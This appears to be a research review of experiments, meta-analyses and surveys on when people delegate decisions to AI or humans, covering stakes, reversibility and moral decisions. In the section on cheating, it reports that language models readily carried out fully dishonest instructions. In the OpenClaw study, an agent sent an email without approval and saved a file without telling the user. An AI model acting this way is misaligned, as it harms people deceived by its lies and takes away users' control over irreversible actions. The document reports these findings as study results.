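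A more innocent possibility is that participants who saw a university let an AI direct real donations reasonably took this as a sign that the AI was competent. An imaginary donation gives no such sign, and neither does a human delegate. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could have an AI direct real donations without letting participants delegate to it. If ratings still rose, participants wouldn't be inflating them to excuse themselves.

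Some people seem to avoid learning how an AI decides, which would help self-serving beliefs last longer. In two further experiments, with 393 and 492 participants, Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, showed people an AI's decision in a moral dilemma or a neutral scenario and then offered an explanation. Most people accepted, but those who wanted to defend their existing views were less likely to, especially when the AI had decided differently from them. A right to an explanation is less useful as a safeguard if the people who most need to reconsider skip it.

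### When the machine does the cheating

Delegation can also make it easier to do something the delegator knows is wrong. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues asked participants to have a machine report the results of die rolls, and they could earn more if it over-reported. When participants had to spell out what the machine should report, they asked for less cheating than when they could pick training examples or set a broad goal, which let them profit from a lie without stating it.

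In other experiments, people gave written instructions to language models or to human agents. They didn't always request more cheating from the models than from the humans, but the models were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicit prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually didn't stop it. Delegating to a compliant machine removes the check that a human agent provides by refusing to lie.

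*Algorithms as partners in crime*, by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, reports online experiments in which people instead had the role of correcting the machine. According to Hüholt and Szech's summary, people leave a machine's decision alone when it benefits them. Someone who is supposed to catch unethical decisions may therefore have a reason to let them pass, even if she notices them.

### Enforcing rules and giving advice

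People are more comfortable with an AI that enforces moral rules than with one that makes them. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues told participants about companies where either an AI or an executive checked that each company followed ethical standards, for example on the treatment of factory workers. In the first of five studies, 259 people rated on a seven-point scale how likely they would be to buy the company's running shoes. The average was 4.88 with the AI and 4.53 with the executive (d = 0.26).

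The researchers attribute the AI's lead to its apparent lack of ulterior motives. In a study about a bank, participants rated such motives at 3.02 for the AI and 4.36 for the executive, and they rated the arrangement about a point higher overall with the AI. But a further test did not support this explanation, because the AI's lead stayed about the same when it should have vanished, after participants read that the AI or the executive had previously put profit before ethics.

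The human in these stories was also easy to outperform, because the companies paid their executives according to profits, which gave them a reason to overlook violations. In the last study, Nyilasy and colleagues replaced the executive with a named human and asked 302 people directly whether this person or an AI would produce more ethical outcomes. On a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI), the average was 47 for enforcing existing rules, which is close to even, and 34 for deciding what the rules should be, which favours the human.

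This fits the objection to algorithms that pursue one goal regardless of everything else. Such rigidity looks heartless when people disagree about the goal, but they want it from an inspector once the company has decided to ban forced labour.

People suspect AI of cold calculation even when it only advises them and they make the decision themselves. Across four experiments with 2,604 people, *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) found that people expect AI advisers to favour the best total outcome, even at some individual's expense, and that they distrust advisers who reason this way. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* quotes the researchers' conclusion that trust depends on both an AI's accuracy and whether people feel comfortable with its moral reasoning.

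Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, had Americans compare advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with answers from The Ethicist, a New York Times column. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. As with medical and legal advice, people can like what a language model writes while distrusting the idea of an AI adviser. Moral advice, however, can't be checked against a later diagnosis or verdict.

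### Where a person stands

The results of these experiments differ largely according to people's roles. Bigman and Gray's participants were observers who had nothing to lose if a human kept making the decisions, so they could freely object to a machine. Participants who had a donation to direct faced a difficult choice themselves, and the AI offered relief from making it.

The observers and donors differed in more than their role, since the observers were rating life-and-death cases and the donors were making a small real choice. Hüholt and Szech cite a study by Freisinger and Schneider that changed only the role and kept the decision the same, using an imaginary round of layoffs. People deciding on their own behalf were more willing to delegate to an AI than people deciding for someone else, while those who might lose their jobs generally preferred a human to decide. In interviews, the main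 reason people gave for delegating was to lighten the burden of responsibility.

The other side also has exceptions. Consumers judging a company from outside welcomed an AI as an inspector, and players who had lost money punished the delegator less if a machine was at fault. People affected by a decision may therefore oppose delegating it to a machine, but be more forgiving of the delegator if it goes wrong.

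Hüholt and Szech also cite Dong and Bocian, who found that people assign more responsibility to an AI for their own wrongdoing than for other people's. A manager who has let software choose whom to dismiss may sincerely believe the software is partly responsible, yet blame another manager for doing the same thing.

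## Experiments that vary the stakes or the chance to undo

Serious decisions tend to differ from trivial ones in several ways at once, so a few research teams have tried to vary only the stakes. Separating the stakes from the chance to undo a mistake has proved harder.

### Six services with the same odds

Filiz and colleagues compared serious and trivial services using their bet on an algorithm that succeeds 70 percent of the time or a human who succeeds 60 percent of the time. Each of 143 students at Ostfalia University in Germany read about only one service: driving passengers, reading MRI scans, assessing criminal case files, matchmaking, choosing recipes for meal boxes or forecasting the weather. They rated how serious the situation was from 0 to 10, then chose who should carry out the service. A card drawn from a pack of ten decided whether they got €4. Seven cards paid out if they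 had chosen the algorithm and six if they had chosen the human, so they had no reason to doubt the odds.

Filiz and colleagues found that students chose the algorithm less often when the consequences were serious. Of those who read about driving, scans or case files, 50.7 percent chose it, compared with 70.8 percent of those who read about the other three services. The researchers had expected serious consequences to make people think harder and choose the algorithm more often. They call the result the "tragedy of algorithm aversion", because people turned down the better option most often where failure would do the most damage.

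The share choosing the algorithm was also lower when students rated the decision as more serious. It dropped by about 4 percentage points for each extra point on the rating, although the margin of error runs from about 0.5 to 7 points.

But the six services differ in more than gravity. Weather forecasters have relied on computers for decades, while driverless taxis were still new when the experiment took place in 2020. Criminal case files raise questions of justice that recipes don't. The students also rated the gravity of choosing recipes, which the researchers considered trivial, at 7.87 out of 10, not far below the 8.68 they gave criminal case files. Perhaps they were thinking like the owner of a meal-box company, who loses customers if the food is bad.

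Filiz and colleagues tried to rule out other explanations by regrouping the services according to features such as familiarity or the need for empathy. Of the ten ways to divide six services into two groups of three, only the division by gravity produced a statistically significant gap, though a division by how established the technology is came close. This check is limited because any two of these divisions differ by swapping just one pair of services, such as matchmaking and MRI scans. Six services are too few to show which of their many differences matters.

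### One company, two sizes of consequence

Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, avoided most of these problems by giving all the participants the same scenario. They asked 150 students to imagine working in management at a large company that needed outside guidance on a complex decision. The company could follow a respected management consultant, who succeeds in 60 cases out of 100, or a specialised computer program, which succeeds in 70. Half the students read that the outcome would barely affect turnover and profit. The other half read that success would significantly increase both, while failure would cut them dramatically and might destroy the company.

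The share of students who preferred the consultant was 17.3 percent when little was at stake and 30.7 percent when the company's survival was at stake. The p-value was 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, which means that a gap at least this large would turn up in about one experiment in 18 even if the stakes had no effect. The true gap could be anything from almost nothing to about 27 percentage points.

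The result looks much stronger among the 99 business students, where the share choosing the consultant rose from 11.5 percent at low stakes to 36.2 percent at high stakes (p = 0.008). Filiz and colleagues suggest that these students may be more familiar with such decisions. But their published counts imply that the other 51 students leaned slightly the other way, with 7 of 23 choosing the consultant at low stakes and 6 of 28 at high stakes. These groups are so small that the reversal probably means little, but it is a reason not to put much weight on the business students alone.

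If the effect is real, it departs from the expected-loss benchmark, under which higher stakes don't justify switching to an adviser who fails more often. The effect is also fairly small, since 69 percent of students followed the program even when the company's existence was under threat.

The high-stakes story made the possible loss harder to undo as well as larger. A company can recover from a slight dip in profits the next year, but not from bankruptcy. The experiment therefore can't show whether the students who moved to the consultant were reacting to the size of the loss or to its permanence.

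In both experiments, the students' own payment did not depend on the stakes in the story. Choosing the human cost them 40 cents on average in the first, whether the story was about tumours or recipes, and 10 cents in the second, whether or not the company might collapse. Higher stakes meant larger losses only for imaginary patients or shareholders. In the second experiment, a student who felt that a responsible manager would hire the consultant could do so for 10 cents.

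In 2023 Filiz and colleagues doubted that paying €8 instead of €4 would have made much difference. The later experiment does not settle that question either. Filiz and colleagues propose a version in which each person faces both situations and earns more for success in the serious one.

### Losing money or failing to gain it

*Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?* (Bizer, Filiz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment run in the same laboratory and the same two weeks of 2024. All 200 students first earned money by working through 50 rounds of a tedious coding task. Half received a €5 note and then had to make an investment that could lose them €3. The other half earned €2 and made an investment that could gain them €3. They could leave the investment to a robo-adviser, which is a program that manages money, or to a human expert. The robo-adviser failed 30 percent of the time and the expert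 40 percent.

In both groups, everyone ended up with either €2 or €5, and choosing the robo-adviser paid €4.10 on average, compared with €3.80 for the expert. Yet 23 percent of those who faced a loss chose the expert, compared with 9 percent of those who faced a gain (p = 0.007). The researchers had predicted the reverse because they expected fear of losing money to push people towards the safer option.

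Bizer and colleagues connect this with the experiments on the gravity of decisions, since losing €3 one has worked for feels more serious than missing out on €3. But €3 depended on the choice in both groups, so the students were responding to how the same outcomes were described, not to a difference in monetary stakes.

Other researchers have found that people are more willing to delegate to an algorithm when they could lose money. *Humans' Use of AI Assistance* reports several studies in which people who earned rewards for good performance strongly preferred human help, even when the AI had outperformed the human. When they instead lost money for poor performance, they delegated to the human and the AI at similar rates. The pattern held across different incentive sizes. The researchers attribute it to the threat of loss making people more alert to their situation.

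In three studies reported in *Rise of the machines*, Candrian and Scherer (2022) found that participants preferred delegating to an AI over delegating to a human, especially when the decisions involved losses. They start from earlier evidence that people delegate too little to one another because delegating means giving up control and depending on someone else's actions. People may be somewhat less reluctant to delegate to an AI. Hüholt and Szech similarly found that the preference for an AI delegate was stronger when a donation was real.

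The findings may differ partly because people were choosing between different options. Bizer and colleagues' students had to choose either the expert or the robo-adviser and couldn't invest the money themselves. Candrian and Scherer asked whether people would give up control at all. Someone who would rather pick her own shares than trust a fund manager is reluctant to delegate to humans, but that reluctance can't show up in a forced choice between an expert and a robo-adviser.

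The human also differed between experiments. A manager or investor who relies on a "capital market expert" can point to the expert's credentials if things go wrong, but has less to point to after relying on a human agent or assistant with no special standing. Credentials might matter more when there is a loss to explain, although none of these experiments tested that.

The studies also had very different starting points. Only 9 percent of Bizer and colleagues' students chose the human when they stood to gain, so there was little aversion to the algorithm that the loss wording could reduce. In *Humans' Use of AI Assistance*, people began with a strong preference for the human, so most of the room for change was towards the AI. In both studies the threat of loss moved people away from the option they otherwise favoured, perhaps because it made them hesitate over their usual choice. That can't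 be a general rule, though, because Candrian and Scherer's participants moved further towards the option they already preferred.

### Judging a mistake after it has happened

The severity of a mistake's consequences could also affect how people react to it afterwards. Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021), in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, analysed the reactions of 709 people to a story about John, who is short of money and is mistakenly rejected for a job or a mortgage. In the milder version, he keeps his house by cutting back on food and leisure for a couple of months. In the harsher one, he loses the house and has to stay with a friend. Some participants read that a human had made the mistake, others that an algorithm had.

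Participants found the algorithm's mistake less acceptable than the human's (2.59 against 2.81 on a five-point scale), and they were much more inclined to stop using the algorithm than to fire the human (3.38 against 2.44). The harsher outcome made the mistake slightly less acceptable overall, but it didn't widen the gap between human and algorithm, except on remedies. People were less inclined to recommend training for the human after the harsher outcome (4.03) than after the milder one (4.30), but they wanted to improve the algorithm just as much in both cases.

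This need not contradict the Ostfalia experiments, because participants here judged a past mistake and didn't have to decide who should handle the next application. A person might judge algorithms no more harshly after a grave mistake than after a mild one, and still not want them to make grave decisions in the first place. The participants also only observed John's misfortune, whereas the Ostfalia students played decision-makers and, in the investment experiment, risked their own earnings.

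The range of severity in Renier and colleagues' stories was also narrow, and even in the milder one a man cuts back on food to keep his home. The gap in punishment is hard to interpret as well. People may be more reluctant to fire a person than to drop a piece of software simply because firing takes away someone's livelihood.

### A larger bonus at risk

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, varied how much participants themselves could lose. They asked 85 online workers to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from an AI. One group had a fixed payment. The other was told that each mistake on half the reviews would take 80 cents from a possible $2 bonus, and each mistake on the rest would take 10 cents from a possible $1 bonus, but the researchers paid everyone the same bonus.

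People with 80 cents at risk switched to the AI's correct answers more often than people who received a fixed payment. Those with 10 cents at risk were less likely than the fixed-payment group to keep their own correct answer when the AI was wrong. Haduong and Smith conclude that pressure helps people use advice more appropriately.

The effects were tiny, however, at about 0.02 on a scale where 1 would mean complete separation between the groups. Accuracy was 48 or 49 percent in every condition, no better than guessing. People spent an average of 69 seconds considering the advice when the stakes were high and 63 when they were low, but that difference could be due to chance. In a second experiment, 76 people also saw which words had influenced the AI, and the advantage at high stakes was no longer detectable.

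The benchmark implies that people should check more carefully as the stakes rise. These workers perhaps did so slightly, but extra care is of little use to someone who can't tell a fake review from a real one. The researchers also chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them, which made its advice much less useful than a typical system's. The workers always had the final say, so the experiment concerns advice rather than delegation.

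### An email that nobody can recall

Researchers can study reversibility directly with AI agents, because only some of an agent's actions are easy to undo. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, write that no earlier research had worked out whether stakes or reversibility matters more to users when the two conflict. They had 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech give five tasks to OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

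| Task | Stakes | Researchers' label | Trust | Wish to approve first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | Reversible | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Irreversible | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | Reversible | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Reversible | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which version of an assignment to submit | High | Irreversible | 3.80 | 2.40 |

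All 20 students commented that the agent had sent the email without asking, and one wanted a safeguard even after telling the agent to send it. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret": the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without approval. The task with the highest stakes produced the weakest wish for approval, so high stakes alone were not enough to make students want a say.

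It is harder to show that irreversibility made the difference. The researchers labelled the assignment check irreversible too, since a student can't take back a submitted file. But the agent only identified the right version, and the student could look at it before submitting. The two tasks therefore differ largely in whether the agent acts or only advises.

The email also differed from the other tasks in being addressed to another person, so embarrassment may have mattered as much as permanence. The students rated the agent's success lowest on this task, at 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for every other task, so some of the lost trust may reflect the quality of the writing. Eight of the 20 students were also surprised when the agent saved their schedule as a file without telling them. A file is easy to delete, so people seem to mind undisclosed actions even when they can easily undo them.

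Wanting to approve an email before it goes out fits the benchmark, but it doesn't show that people prefer humans, because the study had no human assistant for comparison. Most people would probably also want to read a letter that a new secretary had written in their name.

In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), participants trusted an agent more, and worried less about privacy, when its autonomy varied with the risk than when it had none. Full autonomy made no detectable difference. The agent's autonomy depended on risk, however, not on whether its actions could be undone.

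Participants in the £1 investment experiment could cancel the investment beforehand but couldn't get their money back after it had gone wrong, so the option to cancel didn't test reversibility either.

### Separating the size of a loss from its permanence

Pochampally and colleagues think the next experiment should vary reversibility and visibility to other people independently while holding the stakes constant. To learn whether reversibility affects the choice between a human and an algorithm, researchers would also have to vary whose mistakes people can undo, the human's or the algorithm's.

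Such an experiment could build on the Ostfalia design. Suppose participants earn €20 and then let either a program or a human expert invest part of it. They know that the program fails 30 percent of the time and the expert 40 percent. For some participants a failure costs €1, and for others €10. A refund returns half of the loss, but the researchers vary whose failures it covers. With €10 at stake, the average lasting losses would be:

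| Failures covered by the refund | Program | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| None | €3.00 | €4.00 |
| Both | €1.50 | €2.00 |
| Only the program's | €1.50 | €4.00 |
| Only the expert's | €3.00 | €2.00 |

With €1 at stake, every figure would be a tenth as large and the better choice in each row would be the same. Someone who cares only about the average lasting loss would choose the expert in the last row and the program in the other three. If people in the first row moved towards the expert when the loss rose from €1 to €10, they would be responding to the size of the stakes. If they then moved back when both options came with a refund, the permanence of the loss would be part of what had deterred them from using the program, even though it affected both options equally.

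The stakes in losing ten euros are still much lower than in a decision about a mortgage or a tumour, but participants would at least bear the loss themselves. The researchers could also let participants invest the money themselves, which would show whether people are avoiding the program or avoiding delegation altogether. Another version could require participants to find the mistake and claim the refund within a day, as with a cooling-off period. This would measure how many people look for the mistake, which matters because a right to undo does little for those who never look.

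## Meta-analyses of the experiments

Few experiments vary the stakes while keeping the decision the same, but hundreds have compared how people react to humans and to algorithms, for decisions ranging from choosing a film to granting parole. Meta-analyses pool these results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Researchers can then check whether studies that share a feature, such as a decision with serious consequences, tend to have larger effects than the rest.

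### A small average with a wide spread

On average, people prefer humans to AI only slightly. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effects from 76,142 people and found an average effect of d = −0.21. At that size, if one randomly chosen person rated a human and another rated an AI, the human would get the higher rating about 56 percent of the time. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) found an average of −0.15 across 287 effects.

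Results vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular study. The full results, which Zehnle and colleagues published online as *Descriptive Statistics*, include a 95 percent prediction interval from −1.20 to 0.78. The effect in a comparable new study should therefore usually fall between a very strong preference for the human and a strong preference for the AI. If the underlying effects follow a bell curve, about a third of them favour the AI.

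The average also mixes different kinds of aversion. For 275 of the 440 effects, the dataset doesn't record whether the AI performed better or worse than the human. Where the AI was worse, the average was −0.53, which looks more like good sense than bias. It was −0.23 where the two were equal and −0.11 where the AI was better, though the last could be due to chance. Only the 35 effects with a better AI can show aversion in the strict sense. Paid experiments have shown that some people turn down an option they know to be better, but the meta-analysis provides little evidence that this is typical.

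### Differences between domains

Zehnle and colleagues also grouped the effects by the AI's purpose. The margins of error below are about two standard errors in each direction.

| Domain | Average d | Margin of error | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | −0.80 | ±0.71 | 7 |
| Legal and public safety | −0.45 | ±0.26 | 28 |
| Social welfare | −0.40 | ±0.10 | 15 |
| Investing and finance | −0.26 | ±0.22 | 60 |
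| Healthcare | −0.19 | ±0.20 | 55 |
| Entertainment and lifestyle | −0.18 | ±0.12 | 81 |
| Operations and management | −0.12 | ±0.12 | 167 |

The transport figure comes from only seven effects, and the true average could be anywhere from −0.1 to −1.5. Even its difference from operations and management could be due to chance. There is clearer evidence that aversion is stronger in law and in social welfare than in operations and management. However, the margin of error for social welfare may be misleadingly narrow, because this statistical method tends to understate error when a category contains few studies.

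Healthcare and entertainment have almost the same average effect. If the stakes were the main reason for aversion, we would expect more of it in healthcare, where a wrong diagnosis can kill someone, than in entertainment.

### Testing the stakes directly

*Not all AI is created equal*, an article from Esade, the business school where Valenzuela teaches, quotes her as saying that responses are most negative in high-stakes domains such as transport, law and social welfare. Healthcare doesn't fit that pattern, and the direct test was inconclusive. The team classified each task as having high or low consequences, and the average was −0.28 for the 162 high-consequence effects and −0.17 for the other 278. Chance could account for the difference of 0.11 (p = 0.11), but the margin of error is about 0.14 either way, so the true difference could also be as large as 0.25, which is more than the average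 aversion across all the studies.

Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because experiments on parole decisions and experiments on playlists differ in much more than their stakes. The same is true of the six services in Filiz and colleagues' study.

Law and welfare may attract more aversion because they raise moral questions. Holding other characteristics constant, Li and colleagues found that acceptance of AI was 0.20 lower for tasks that involved moral judgment and 0.23 lower for those that involved sensitive personal data. It was only 0.06 lower when the outcome could affect people other than the user, and that difference could be due to chance. This is consistent with Dietvorst and Bartels' finding that people's moral convictions about a choice predicted their preference for a human, while the importance of the choice did not.

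The kind of risk also affects how people rate automated agents compared with humans, at least in customer service. Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, analysed 1,191 effects on how warm, competent and humanlike customers find the two kinds of agent. Automated agents usually got lower ratings, but the gap was mostly smaller for tasks that might turn out badly, such as financial advice, and for tasks that might embarrass the customer. For example, a pupil who gives a wrong answer may feel less judged by a program than by a tutor. The gap was mostly larger when the customer might lose face in front of bystanders. These ratings don't show which agent customers would choose, but they suggest that not every kind of risk pushes people towards humans.

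Willingness to rely on an algorithm may also depend on who bears the risk. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises another meta-analysis, in which the preference for human advice was weaker when the decision had little personal relevance. In an experiment about prison sentences, for example, the stakes are very high for the defendant but not for a participant reading about the trial.

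Neither Zehnle's team nor Li's classified tasks by whether a mistake could be undone, so their results can't show whether reversibility matters.

### How much the algorithm does, and whom it replaces

The AI's autonomy made a clearer difference than the stakes. Zehnle and colleagues found an average of −0.28 when the AI had extensive autonomy and −0.05 when it had limited autonomy, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. In Li and colleagues' analysis, acceptance was 0.34 lower when the AI carried out the task than when it gave advice that people could ignore. Both results fit the idea that some people who turn down an algorithm object to its level of autonomy.

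However, these comparisons are between studies that may also differ in other ways. Schaap and colleagues changed how much control people had over an investment within a single experiment, and this change hardly affected people's preferences.

People's preferences also depend on their task in the experiment. In the meta-analysis that the American Marketing Association summarises, people who had to decide whether to follow advice preferred a human's, while those who only evaluated what a human or an AI had produced had no significant preference. The lack of preference is consistent with the strong objections of Bigman and Gray's observers, who were judging whether a machine should make a decision at all, not how good its answer was.

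Some apparent dislike of algorithms may be respect for experts. The average effect in Zehnle and colleagues' dataset was −0.27 when the human was an expert and 0.01 when the human was not, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.012). About four in five effects came from comparisons with an expert, so the overall average of −0.21 depends heavily on which humans researchers chose. This difference helps reconcile the medical experiments with those of Logg and colleagues, whose participants often compared an algorithm with ordinary people.

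A study in which patients prefer a consultant to a program is weak evidence of how they would choose between the program and an overworked clerk.

People also favoured the human more strongly in studies where each participant judged both options (−0.38) than in those where each judged only one (−0.19). In Bigman and Gray's surgery experiments, a direct comparison helped the computer, but participants could see that it had the better record. Perhaps comparing the two makes people think about what the machine lacks, unless they can see performance figures.

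Neither age nor the share of women in a sample had a detectable effect in either meta-analysis. Only 13 of Zehnle and colleagues' 440 effects came from studies in which the AI gave an explanation, which is too few to judge whether explanations help.

### Capability and personal treatment

In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when people will favour an AI over a human. Their meta-analysis, published in *Psychological Bulletin*, covers 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people favour AI only if it seems more capable than humans at the task and the task doesn't seem to need personal treatment. People preferred the AI when both conditions held (d = 0.27) and the human otherwise (d = −0.50). According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud but resist it for therapy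 and job interviews.

The dataset includes experiments by Dietvorst, Logg, Longoni, Bigman and Gray and their colleagues, so it doesn't independently confirm what they found. It does allow a comparison across 93 kinds of decision. In their supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues give separate averages for the four combinations of the two conditions, here after the removal of eight outliers:

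| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

How capable AI seemed made a large difference when personal treatment seemed unnecessary, but almost none when it seemed necessary. The most surprising figure is −0.43, which suggests that people want a human when personal treatment seems necessary, even if AI seems better at the job. That figure comes from only 27 effects in 14 samples, though. People also don't reliably favour AI when it seems more capable and personal treatment seems unnecessary. The supplement's 80 percent prediction interval for that group runs from −0.14 to 0.67, so some new studies should still find a preference for the human.

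MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* explains that a group of coders rated the AI's capability and the need for personal treatment in each context. If the researchers had instead asked the same participants which option they preferred and which was more capable, both answers might have expressed one attitude, and this framework might only have restated people's choices without explaining them.

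The framework does more than describe results after the fact, because those ratings could have failed to predict participants' preferences, as some others did. Qin and colleagues had 13 coders rate how much each decision called for logical reasoning and how much it involved emotions. They then tried three other pairs of conditions that used one or both of these ratings, and none significantly predicted when people would favour AI.

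But the framework may still be more of a good description than an explanation. The same intuition may make participants want a human therapist and coders think therapy needs personal treatment, and the framework doesn't explain where that intuition comes from. Longoni and colleagues' experiments are better evidence of a cause, because resistance disappeared when they described an AI's care as personalised. Zehnle and colleagues found a weaker pattern in the same direction. The average was −0.13 when the AI took account of a person's uniqueness and −0.24 when it did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

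A single rating for each decision also hides disagreements between the people involved. MIT Sloan gives the example of a recruiter who sees sorting CVs as impersonal, while the applicants see their applications as very personal. A general impression that AI is capable also differs from a known track record. A known track record persuaded Longoni and colleagues' participants, even though medical care is a standard example of a task that seems to need personal treatment.

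The framework leaves out stakes and reversibility. A cancer diagnosis is personal, but it is also serious, and a missed tumour may be impossible to treat later. The need for personal treatment could therefore partly be a proxy for how serious the decision is.

The two large meta-analyses also have conflicting results on robots. Zehnle and colleagues found much stronger aversion to AI described as a robot (−0.83) than to AI described as an algorithm (−0.24), whereas Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms. The −0.83 comes from only 13 effects, which may partly explain the conflict.

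### Less aversion since 2020

Aversion is smaller in more recent experiments. In Zehnle and colleagues' dataset, the average was −0.42 for studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 for those since 2020. In the recent studies, people no longer favoured the human when judging competence or performance (0.02), but they still did in their feelings (−0.17) and behaviour (−0.19).

Researchers asked different questions in different years, so part of the change could come from differences in the tasks they studied. Li and colleagues allowed for several such differences and still found that acceptance rose by 0.02 a year.

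Esade's article says that resistance has declined especially since 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. But Zehnle and colleagues' dataset ends in 2023 and Qin and colleagues' in 2022, so most participants had probably never used such a chatbot. If Qin and colleagues are right, better AI should make people more willing to use it for impersonal tasks but not for personal ones. Millions of people now ask ChatGPT about their health, which suggests that this boundary is less firm, or that people don't regard asking for advice as handing over a decision.

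### Attitudes and behaviour

These datasets contain little evidence about real choices. Only 21 of Zehnle and colleagues' 440 effects come from field settings, and only 7 of Li and colleagues' 287 from real-world settings. Zehnle and colleagues conclude that aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic. Their average effect was closer to zero when participants had real incentives (−0.16, against −0.22 without them) and when researchers measured actual behaviour (−0.14, against −0.23), but slightly further from zero in field settings (−0.25, against −0.21). None of these three differences is statistically significant on its own.

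Other meta-analyses disagree about whether people's behaviour is more favourable to AI than their attitudes. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025) analysed 943 effects from marketing and found that customers were sceptical of robots, chatbots and algorithms but chose them or bought from them much as they did with human staff. Li and colleagues found that acceptance was 0.27 lower for behaviour than for attitudes after they allowed for other differences between studies.

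Li and colleagues count what people say they intend to do as behaviour, while Gelbrich and colleagues treat intentions separately. The marketing studies also cover purchases such as a coffee from a robot, where a disappointed customer loses little, so these studies are a poor guide to what the same person would do about surgery.

Li and colleagues found that acceptance of AI was 0.36 higher when participants could earn extra money for good performance. Such payments give people a reason to look for the more accurate option, and the increase is harder to reconcile with a fixed dislike of algorithms.

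### Attempts to reduce aversion

Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 89 effects from 32 experiments that tried to make people less averse to algorithms. The average improvement was 0.23 on a scale very close to d. Changing the context in which the person and the algorithm interact worked better, with an effect of 0.55, than changing either the person or the algorithm. The researchers suggest further tests of telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and of describing the task in more objective terms.

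Either method could increase the use of a bad algorithm as easily as a good one, because neither includes information about how often the algorithm is wrong. Under the expected-loss benchmark, the aim should be to get people to choose whichever option causes less lasting harm, which will sometimes be the human. Publishing the error rates of both the algorithm and the human would do more to help people make that choice.

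## Surveys that compare many domains

Meta-analyses compare domains by pooling experiments that used different questions and methods. In a survey, researchers can ask the same people the same question about dozens of tasks, so a gap between their answers on travel and medicine is less likely to come from a difference in method.

### Nine areas of life

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults about AI agents between April and July 2026. They wrote 45 tasks, five for each of nine areas of life, and each person considered one randomly chosen task from every area. The main question was how much of the task people would want an AI system to do if the system could do all of it, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

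| Area | Average automation wanted | Two of the five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | Booking flights and hotels; writing a packing list |
| Communication | 2.37 | Translating; scheduling appointments |
| Learning | 2.26 | Practising a language; debugging code |
| Household | 2.09 | Finding recipes; checking for gas leaks |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | Cancelling unused subscriptions; tracking a budget |
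| Work | 1.96 | Preparing expense claims; sorting job applicants |
| Physical health | 1.95 | Finding possible explanations for symptoms; planning workouts |
| Creative work | 1.93 | Drafting stories; editing videos |
| Mental health | 1.51 | Keeping a journal; finding ways to cope with stress |

The domains at the two ends of the table fit the common-sense rule that algorithms should make the small decisions, but those in the middle don't. People wanted about as much automation in physical health as in creative work, although a missed symptom can kill someone. They wanted more in personal finance than in either.

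The tasks also have lower stakes than the area names suggest. None of the health tasks involves surgery or prescribing a drug, and none of the finance tasks involves investing money, so the finance score of 2.07 doesn't mean that people would let an agent manage their pension. The tasks received fewer than 60 answers each on average, so Wheeler and colleagues did not compare individual tasks statistically.

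Answers about finance were more divided than their average suggests. In 17.0 percent of answers people would hand over the entire task, and in 18.7 percent they would hand over nothing. Because each person saw only one task, this split could come from differences between people or between tasks. For example, people might gladly let an agent cancel unused subscriptions but refuse to let it combine all their bank accounts in one place.

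Everyone in Wheeler and colleagues' sample had to have used AI before, 62 percent had a positive attitude towards it, and 54 percent used language models at least daily. By contrast, half of the American adults surveyed for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Wheeler and colleagues' averages therefore probably overstate how much the general public would delegate, though the order of the areas may be more reliable.

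### Whether stakes predict the answers

The survey came closest to measuring stakes by asking how much each task's results affected the person's own long-term well-being or identity, and how much the task influenced the well-being of people they cared about. Neither answer predicted how much automation people wanted. For each extra point on the five-point scales, the automation score rose by 0.012 for effects on oneself and fell by 0.019 for effects on others, and both changes could be due to chance. The margins of error also make a large effect unlikely. Even if a task went from not affecting loved ones at all to affecting them a great deal, the score would fall by at most about a quarter of a point, compared with a gap of 0.89 between travel and mental health.

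Trust in the AI mattered far more, with each extra point of trust adding 0.47 to the score. People also wanted more automation if they liked the idea of the AI taking the lead (0.20 per point), had already used AI for the task (0.16) or expected to save money (0.07 per point). They wanted less if they worried that their lives would become less exciting or fulfilling (−0.08 per point). Privacy worries made no detectable difference once the analysis included these other factors.

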